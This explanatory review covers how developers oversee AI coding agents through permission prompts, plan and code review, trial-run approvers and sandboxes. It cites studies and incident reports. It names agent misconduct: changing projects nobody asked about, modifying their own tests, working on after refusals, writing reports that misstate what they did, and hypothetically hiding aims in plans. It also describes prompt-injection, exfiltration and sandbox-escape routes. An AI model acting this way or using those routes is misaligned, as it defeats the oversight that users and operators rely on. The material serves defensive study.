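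The share of developers who say they read carefully depends on the question. Elsewhere in the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. People may also overstate how careful they are, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. Neither figure is easy to reconcile with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. This could be because the two groups differed, or because people read a command carefully and still don't see what it will do.

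Many respondents check some requests more closely than others. About three quarters (76.6%) looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. This is a sensible use of limited time and probably works against visibly destructive commands, but it works poorly when a harmful command looks familiar. In Scale X's game, players caught most attempts to wipe the whole machine but usually approved a routine-looking project script that sent data out.

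Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type.

That total sounds worse than the separate rates, partly because it counts every developer who is lax about even one type of action. But if laxness about one type were unrelated to laxness about the others, even a rate of 21% for all seven would have produced a total of about 81%. The actual total is lower because some developers approve many types of action without close reading, while 36% do not often do so for any.

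Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly more careful about approving actions. About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 100 people in each group, the survey can't rule out a moderate benefit from careful code review.

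Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny. These four included destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Developers who inspect diffs may also simply be more careful.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than others, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards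 to compensate.

How much freedom developers gave agents depended more on the developer than on the kind of work. Across 11 kinds of activity, from documentation to security, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy and differences between activities explained only 2.1%, leaving most of it unexplained. Still, a developer deciding how far to trust an agent with a deployment may be relying more on a general habit than on a judgement about deployments.

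Both surveys have the usual weaknesses of volunteer samples. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their contacts, social media and Reddit, and may have attracted people with strong views on permissions. Wu and colleagues used LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out incomplete, duplicate, hurried and suspicious ones. They also did not ask about saved allow rules, which determine the prompts a developer sees. Neither survey shows how many of the quick approvals were mistakes, since approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review may be reasonable.

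### Leaving the prompts behind

When prompts become too much, many Claude Code users write "allow rules" that let shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule as of June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for whole programming languages, such as `Bash(python:*)`. A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so a rule like this allows almost everything that a rule for all commands would. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, which Anthropic's wording leaves unclear, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything.

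At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes people who once saved a narrow rule for running tests, so it overstates how many have given up on prompts. The 25% is better evidence of that, although Anthropic doesn't report how many of those sessions ran on isolated machines, where skipping prompts is much less risky.

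Turning off all permission prompts is the easiest way to escape approval fatigue, and the most dangerous. In an earlier article, Anthropic described this setting and one alternative, a sandbox, which needs configuring for each new capability. Someone annoyed by prompts in the middle of a task is unlikely to stop and configure a sandbox. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

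These ways of avoiding prompts reduce the protection that prompts give overall. Suppose dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and users in the rest catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The overall catch rate is then about 10%, before counting any allow rules.

A saved rule also stays in effect after the developer's mood has changed. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, and that software shouldn't treat them as a preference for the same decision in future.

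### Oversight at other points

Missing dangers at the prompt would matter less if developers caught them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that experienced users do supervise, but differently. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to around 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interpreted the two increases together as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

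The numbers fit that account, but also less comforting ones. Someone who approves each action individually can redirect the agent at the prompt and has less need to interrupt it, so part of the rise in interruptions may be corrections that users previously made at the prompt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The two trends also don't show that the same people both auto-approve and interrupt more. Some experienced users may auto-approve everything without watching, while others watch closely and interrupt often.

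Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done properly. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The other three reasons Anthropic lists are that the developer had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have stopped a dangerous step.

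Similarly, Wu and colleagues' respondents stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). About a third had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

It is unclear how much developers watch their agents work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports much less watching among 17 experienced developers interviewed in July and August 2025. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked tended to skim. The developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers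 mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so watching may have seemed pointless. Agents now run for longer, which makes watching more useful but also more tedious.

Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish four forms of oversight: setting limits and standing instructions in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work afterwards. The developers talked most about reviewing, but they also put a lot of effort into planning because it saved them from reviewing and repairing a bad result later. They broke tasks into pieces that they could test separately, questioned the agent's design choices and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave everything to the agent, because it would make a technical decision in one part of a project and contradict it hours later in another.

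This interest in design helps explain why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started carrying it out.

Planning can also create false confidence. Several interviewees treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." If the agent departs from the plan, such a developer may find out only from the result.

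Code is harder to review now because agents produce so much of it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who reported that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading them all would take 20 to 40 hours. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

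Developers also find code they didn't write harder to judge. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Another read every line of a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and shipped it. Each time the agent fixes something, the reviewer has to recheck everything the fix might have affected.

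So reviewers skim method names, ask a second agent for its opinion, or take passing tests as proof that the code works. Tests are the best of these substitutes because they run the code instead of describing it. But they catch only what somebody thought to test, and *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out that agents may modify their own tests. Other developers still read everything, including one interviewee who approved every line in serious projects because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

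### Harms that are over before anyone looks

Checking plans and code works well when a harm develops slowly or leaves evidence in the code. The table applies this to six common problems, assuming the developer is reasonably attentive.

| Problem | Reading the plan | Watching and interrupting | Reviewing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands the task | Often prevents it | Limits the wasted work | Catches it late |
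| The agent changes code nobody asked it to change | Helps if the plan mentions it | Can cut it short | Shows it in the diff |
| New code contains a hidden defect | Rarely helps | Rarely helps | Catches some defects |
| The agent installs a malicious package | Helps if the plan names the package | Usually too late | May show the package after its code has run |
| The agent deletes live data | Helps if the plan mentions it | Usually too late | Too late |
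| The agent sends out a key or customer data | Rarely helps | Usually too late | Often finds no trace |

Plan review works best against misunderstandings, the most common reason developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave for stepping in. It can also prevent an overeager action if the agent announces it, but often the agent doesn't. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which its permissions allowed. A diff of the whole workspace would have shown the extra edits, and version control could probably have reversed them.

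Prompt injection gets past plan review more easily. The developer approves the plan before the agent has read most of the web pages, packages and files the task involves, any of which may contain the hostile instructions. The agent can therefore write an honest plan and still be compromised while carrying it out. A misaligned model may also write a misleading plan, since a model that hides its aims would have no reason to submit them for approval.

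A developer watching an agent has time to stop it when it has spent ten minutes on the wrong design, but can't reliably stop a command that deletes a table or uploads a file within a second of appearing on the screen. To prevent that, the developer would have to notice an earlier sign, such as the agent looking for credentials that the task doesn't need. A permission prompt holds the same command until the developer responds. This pause is the main advantage of a prompt over watching, and a developer who approves by reflex loses it.

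Even refusing a request may not enforce the limit a developer has in mind. One interviewee, using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. It may have found a permitted way to do the work, as agents often do after a refusal, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set.

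Most actions leave time for a later check. Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million agent actions taken through its API, about half in software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share applies to a coding agent that takes 500 actions a day, about four a day couldn't be undone, even if a code review at the end of the day caught them.

Some of these actions never appear in the code. An agent can print an access key, send it to an outside address and then write a correct bug fix, and even a careful review of that fix would not reveal the leak. The owner has to learn of the leak before replacing the key, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did.

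## Can a better prompt show what an action will do?

A developer can understand every word of a permission prompt and still approve a command that destroys the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. Make is a program that runs named jobs, which each project defines in a text file called the Makefile. In one project, the `clean` job deletes the `build/` folder, which the second half of the command then recreates, but in another it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the project's recorded history.

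The request and the command are the same in both projects, so a prompt that shows only the command looks identical. Experience may even mislead the person reading it, because an expert knows that `make clean` normally removes files nobody needs.

### Effects that the command text leaves out

The expert could open the Makefile first, which takes a few seconds if the file shows what it deletes. But the Makefile may call a script that calls another script, or run a compiled program whose source code isn't in the project. Some commands also run code that nobody on the team wrote. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs `cargo build`, the standard build command for the Rust language, in a project with a malicious dependency. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key, a credential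 for logging in to other machines, and changes the user's shell settings.

Other prompts contain the relevant information, but in a form few people would work through. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a small script that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and searched for the result. The dialog also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have allowed later edits to other files without approval. The longest command Codex produced in their tests was 330 characters long.

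Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and mostly from GitHub. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated impact. A report could have several causes, and problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31, they had received a prompt that didn't tell them what the command would do to their files. Six reports must involve both problems.

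A clearer dialog could have helped directly in the 31 reports, about 11% of the total. It could have helped in the others only if clearer prompts had persuaded users to leave prompting on. Zhong and colleagues think users switch prompting off partly because the prompts are uninformative. That is plausible, but habituation and time pressure would remain even if every prompt were clear.

These counts are a poor measure of how often each problem occurs. People tend to publish spectacular failures, and a user who never learns that a build command leaked a key can't report it. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

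Rules that match command text can miss what a command will do, just as people who read it can. In 52 of the reports, a command filter failed for this reason. For example, blocking `rm` doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the same file. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

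Sometimes even a complete description of an action isn't enough to judge it, because the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note get the agent to save the individual invoice entries in `report.csv`, and the agent then proposes to email that file to the auditor. The user permits the email tool and has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who remembers the restriction and knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it would break the restriction.

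Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. A coding agent could cause one by copying customer records into a test file to reproduce a bug, committing the new test, and then pushing the project to a public site. Each request would look like normal work.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a similar problem with quantities, in workflows where every action stays within its own limit but the total exceeds a limit that no step checks. For instance, an agent allowed to start any server costing less than $100 a month could start 50 of them.

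In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured a failure of this type with a calendar agent that was allowed to disclose a limited amount of information in total. Running on the model Qwen3-30B, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each step was permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, 20 of 60 runs still exceeded it. With a guard that kept a running total, none did, and the guard didn't block any of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the size of the problem depends on the model. For this type of failure, a better prompt could display the total so far.

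Pandey and colleagues also prove that no prompt about a single run can reveal certain violations reliably. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Take any two runs, t and t′, with the same request and the same free and busy times. The rule is then:

if request(t) = request(t′) and free times(t) = free times(t′), then disclosure(t) = disclosure(t′)

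An assistant breaks this rule if it proposes 10 o'clock when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting but 11 o'clock when the slot is a confidential interview. Either proposal is acceptable by itself. Any single run is consistent with the rule, so a reviewer who sees only one run and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation.

Nine language models that judged such runs one action at a time almost never objected. When Pandey and colleagues showed them both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the problem every time. A person answering prompts faces the same limit. This limit may matter little for everyday coding, though, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no leak of this kind in 80 test episodes. Failures like the one with the invoices look more pressing, and a single run contains the evidence a reviewer needs to catch them.

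### Putting the history on the screen

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that gathers this evidence for the reviewer. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact tool, file and recipient of the pending action, and lists what happened to the file earlier. Just above the buttons, a statement connects the file's history to the pending action: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", followed by what the proposed transfer would do. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind each statement.

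The information comes from a recorder that logs the agent's actual tool calls and their effects. When the agent creates a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the recorded origins, L, of every input:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

This is deliberately cautious, so the system may list an input as one of a file's origins even if the agent copied nothing from it. If the record is incomplete, the system reports the result as unknown instead of treating the action as safe. It also ties the approval to the arguments the person reviewed, since a dialog may misdescribe what runs.

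To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Benign actions approved | Comprehension | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
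| Adds the exact arguments of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Adds the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first interface to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from giving people more information. The last step, from the log to the ledger, only reorganised the same facts. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With 20 people per interface, the study can't show that the reorganisation reduced unsafe approvals.

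People also rejected more harmless actions as the screens showed more information, so some of the improvement could reflect general suspicion. The d′ formula, applied earlier to the browser game, can measure how well people tell safe actions from unsafe ones, separately from how suspicious they are. Using the pooled approval rates, d′ is about 1.26 for the conventional prompt, 1.45 with the arguments, 1.60 with the log and 1.77 with the ledger, so the added information does seem to have helped people tell the difference.

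The volunteers rejected between 8% and 14% of harmless requests, depending on the interface. Under the same model, people who rejected only 3% would catch an estimated 27% of unsafe actions with the conventional prompt and about 46% with the ledger. That would be a large improvement, but even the best screen would let more than half of the unsafe actions through. The estimate assumes that people would read the screen as carefully as the volunteers did, although far fewer than half of real requests are dangerous.

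The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these with the log and the same number with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short for such cases and that people may need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

### Running the command before deciding

The ledger shows where a file came from, but not what an unfamiliar `make clean` will delete. The surest way to find out is to run the command somewhere it can do no damage. *ShellVis* (2026) describes `try`, an existing Linux program that does roughly this. It simulates a command's changes to files, lists the files the command would modify, and lets the user keep or discard the changes.

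Wu, Chen and colleagues built a similar system for coding agents, called Caper, which handles each shell command in five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records the command's requests to the operating system, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords or other protected data.
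4. It gives the report, the user's task, the conversation and the command to an approver, which is a language model.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and passes the output to the agent. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, whose name suggests it checks dependencies. Caper's report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys, and had then tried to connect to outside addresses. The approver blocked the command. In another test, `make migrate` was supposed to update a database but also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command without reading the code behind it. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

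To measure whether an approver can distinguish harm from normal work, the researchers built a benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects that Zhong and colleagues had designed. It contains 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool does what the user requested but also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code is harmless. Approvers who see only the request and the command can't tell the twins apart, so they will block both or allow both, depending on how strict they are. Blocking the safe twin's command is always a mistake because it does no damage.

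| What the model approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| Command and conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver an action's predicted effects prevented at least as much harm as showing it the observed effects, but the predictions left it so uncertain that it also blocked most of the harmless work. When it saw the observed effects, it blocked only one of the 102 harmless counterparts to the dangerous tasks. With six existing approval and rollback systems, between 35.3% and 94.1% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

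On SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks with a wider range of harms, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 19.7% without an approver and at least 14.8% with the other systems. These figures use scoring that Wu, Chen and colleagues changed to correct what they considered errors. Under SABER's original scoring, Caper's rate was 9.0%, still the lowest. However, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without an approver (57.4%).

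These results come from a model approver, so they don't establish what a person would do with the same report. The quality of the judge also matters. When the researchers used a weaker model, adding observed effects cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A person who doesn't recognise a shrinking database as a warning could make the same mistake.

Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, leaves the final decision to a person. It holds an agent's file changes in a temporary area, shows the agent what each command changed, and lets it undo mistakes before the user reviews the remaining changes. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage. In one of the other three, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but took this to be normal. The user could still have rejected the changes, but the experiment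 didn't test whether anyone would.

When Wu, Chen and colleagues tried a version of YoloFS with a different model, 35.3% of their dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. But they judged the files before any final review by a user, so the comparison leaves out the part of YoloFS that depends on a person.

### Effects that nobody can roll back

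Restoring a snapshot recovers deleted files, but it can't recall data that a command has already sent. Caper therefore depends on keeping the network closed during the trial run. The report can then show that a command tried to contact an outside address, but no data leaves the container.

Trial runs work less well for commands meant to change something elsewhere. Running `git push` with no network can show an attempted connection, but not whether the push would start a deployment or what the deployment would do. Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest routing traffic to a recorder that returns placeholder responses. The recorder would capture what the command tried to send, but the real server might respond differently and trigger further actions.

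Code can also behave differently from one run to the next. A malicious tool might detect the trial environment, wait until a later date, or spread its damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before it happens. Its prompt names the file, as in "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?", whichever command is trying to open it. This is much easier to answer than whether to approve `cargo build`, and the user's answer can apply to that file in future instead of to a pattern of command text. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS averaged 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. A program answered the prompts in that test, so it didn't measure how well people would answer them.

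### What fuller prompts cost

The ledger took twice as long to use as a conventional prompt. At the study's median times, reviewing 50 prompts a day would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. The ledger's workload score was also more than 50% higher. Caper's reports are short, with a median of 0.9 KB on SABER, but that is still roughly 150 words to read before each decision.

A summary saves time only if the reader can trust it. One respondent in Wu and colleagues' survey of developers wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it," but the agent's own explanation is a weak basis for approval. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final reports from thousands of real coding sessions with logs of what the agents had done. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. Many of the omitted actions,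 such as opening files, were probably too trivial to include. But the reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when its actions had departed from that plan, which is when a reviewer most needs an accurate account.

Recorded effects are a better source, but the system that interprets them can also be wrong. The monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. For cumulative violations, its detection rate fell from 86% to 64% when some of the recorded events were missing. The researchers gave the 80 volunteers correct statements, and nobody has yet tested whether people notice when the ledger is wrong.

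There is some reason to doubt that a better prompt would show people what an action will do. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of a web-browsing agent's work to make it easier to check. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier study by the same team, a participant read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart contained only two.

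Showing the fuller screen less often would save time. If about four actions a day are irreversible, as estimated in the previous section, reviewing only those at the ledger's median pace would take a little over two minutes a day. The harness would first have to identify them, and the wording of a command is a poor guide, as `make clean` shows. The harness could sort many commands with a trial run, letting them proceed if they change only files the agent can rebuild and asking a person if they touch source code, data or credentials. For a push or a deployment, the prompt would also need information from the remote system, such as which branch will change and what automation will start.

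## Does a sandbox protect better than a prompt?

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict what a command can do, so nobody has to predict what `make clean` will do. It sets the restrictions before the command starts, and they apply whether or not anyone has read the command. In the project where `make clean` deletes both the source code and the commit history, Codex's default sandbox would have let it delete the source, which is in the project folder, but not the history, which the sandbox makes read-only. The developer could then have restored everything up to the last commit.

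### How the limits work

Claude Code's sandbox isolates commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The operating system blocks every other write, however the agent words the command. The sandbox therefore restricts shell commands, which rules on an agent's built-in file tools don't cover. That gap contributed to the problem in 77 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected.

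When a sandboxed program starts other programs, these child processes inherit its limits. A harmful step three scripts deep in `npm test` is therefore under the same limits as the original command.

Commands in the sandbox cannot connect to the internet directly. Their traffic must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against a list of approved ones. When a command needs an address that is not on the list, Claude Code asks the user or, in auto mode, the automated reviewer.

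Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced this sandbox, argues that file limits and network limits each fail without the other. In the malicious `cargo build` example, for instance, the build script read the user's SSH key and changed the shell settings. File limits would stop the script from changing the settings but usually not from reading the key, because Claude Code and Codex both restrict writing far more than reading. Network limits would stop it from sending the key off the machine. Without file limits, however, the script could add a command to the shell settings, and the user's next terminal session would run it with full network access.

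### Asking at the boundary

Claude Code's manual mode asks for permission before most actions that change something, while Codex by default asks only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex's sandbox mode sets what commands can technically do, and a separate approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask.

Besides running shell commands, Codex can act through connectors to outside services, such as a project tracker, and the sandbox doesn't contain those actions. OpenAI therefore has Codex ask the user before some connector actions, and always before any that the connector labels as destructive. This protection depends on the labels being accurate.

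Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure measures only how often users were interrupted. Anthropic described the reduction as safe but didn't report how many harmful actions occurred with and without the sandbox. Its engineers may also not work like other users. Claude Code lets users keep the regular prompts for sandboxed commands, so the reduction comes from a decision to stop asking about actions that the sandbox contains.

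Fewer prompts could still make the remaining ones more useful. At this rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight, and might stay near the 17% catch rate that Anthropic's testers had early in a session. If all the eliminated prompts were harmless, the share of dangerous requests among the rest would also rise about sixfold, which should make people more alert. But at a 17% catch rate, a reviewer still misses about five out of six dangerous requests, and a request to leave the sandbox can be as hard to understand as any other.

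### The case for limits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, divides an agent's risk into how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Better models and safeguards have made failure less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing because people give more capable agents more access. Prompts and automated reviewers aim to make failure less likely, but both sometimes let a dangerous action through. Limits on access to files, networks and credentials cap the damage such an action can do.

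A sandbox also blocks writes outside the project whether they result from an overeager agent, a mistyped path or a prompt injection, so no one has to identify the cause first. In one internal exercise, a member of Anthropic's security team tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and the agent nearly always carried them out. Safeguards that compare an action with the user's wishes could not detect the problem, because the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack.

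The advantage of a sandbox over a prompt is clearest with credentials. If a key never enters the sandbox, no command inside can leak it. Claude Code's cloud version keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. A separate service checks that each push goes to the permitted branch before adding them. The developer therefore doesn't have to catch a push to the wrong branch from a prompt that shows only `git push`.

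Anthropic decides how strongly to isolate an agent based on what its users can judge. Claude Code's users can mostly read shell commands, so it may run a command outside its sandbox if the user agrees. A user who approves out of fatigue can therefore remove the protection. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, instead runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that can access only the folders the user shares with it. In Cowork's original design, no part of the product was allowed to make an exception to this isolation.

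Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since containment lets it sell agents that run with less supervision. But it also described several failures of its own products, and independent tests support the central claim.

### What the limits cost

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents, all running the same model, on tasks with attacks planted in the project or in outside services. They switched individual protections on and off and checked separately whether each attack had worked and whether the agent had done what the user asked.

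| Protection | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation, six agents | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode, six agents | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| File-path limits, Codex | 100% → 0% | 82.2% → 83.6% |
| File-path limits, gptme (an open-source agent) | 90.0% → 0% | 81.4% → 79.2% |
| File-path limits, Claude Code | 97.5% → 97.5% | 82.5% → 85.6% |

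Network isolation stopped nearly every attack, but it also stopped legitimate work that needed the network. The agents failed 162 task checks that they had passed before, and 161 of those involved such work. In one task, installing a required package also sent data to the attacker, so blocking the connection prevented both the installation and the leak.

File limits had almost no downside where they worked. Claude Code's result probably reflects its ordinary rules about file paths rather than its optional sandbox, so it is poor evidence about the sandbox. It does show that settings with the same purpose can have very different effects in two products.

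The test used one model and only two to four tasks for each protection. The network tasks all needed a connection, so a developer whose work is mostly local would lose less. No person answered any prompts, so the results can't be compared directly with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

### Gaps in the boundary

Developers often have to adjust a sandbox before they can work in it. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the sandbox either blocked legitimate work, such as test suites and builds, or left exposed files unprotected. Many agents respond to a blocked command by offering to run it again without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. Codex users on one common version of Linux may also have to install an extra security profile to set up the sandbox. If they can't, OpenAI's instructions include a command that disables a restriction for the whole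 machine.

Many developers start without a sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxing was on by default in Codex and Cursor, optional in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot, and absent from OpenCode. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven agents, reports that building in a sandbox requires thousands of lines of code. It also reports that the makers of one agent, Pi, refused to build a partial sandbox because it "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

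That worry is reasonable, because Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools, its connectors or its hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments). Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient for unattended work and recommends running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

Even specialists can misjudge what a sandbox covers. *SaltBench* (2026) describes a test that seemed to confirm its agent couldn't read stored credentials. The test used shell commands, which the sandbox covered, but the agent also had a file-reading tool that ran outside it. The paper also reports that one of the project's checking programs had no sandbox at all, although a comment in its code described one. The researchers found no sign that an agent had used the gap in its file access.

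A determined attacker can also plant something inside the sandbox that does harm when used outside it. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) found that a sandbox around commands stopped only about a quarter of the attacks by a compromised agent. In some of the attacks that got through, the agent wrote project files that did damage when the developer later ran them normally. The researchers chose these attacks to expose weaknesses, so the proportion is a poor guide to everyday risk. In a related problem, Claude Code acted on settings that came with a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic has since changed the order.

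### What leaves through an approved address

An agent without internet access is often not much use, so developers approve some addresses. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the destination's name but, as Anthropic explains, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can control where a command connects but not what the command sends there.

Anthropic learned from an outside report that data could leave Cowork through an address the product needed in order to function, because the proxy checked only the destination and not whose account would receive the data. The sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic now regards approving an address as granting access to every function available there, and has added a check that a request belongs to the user's own session.

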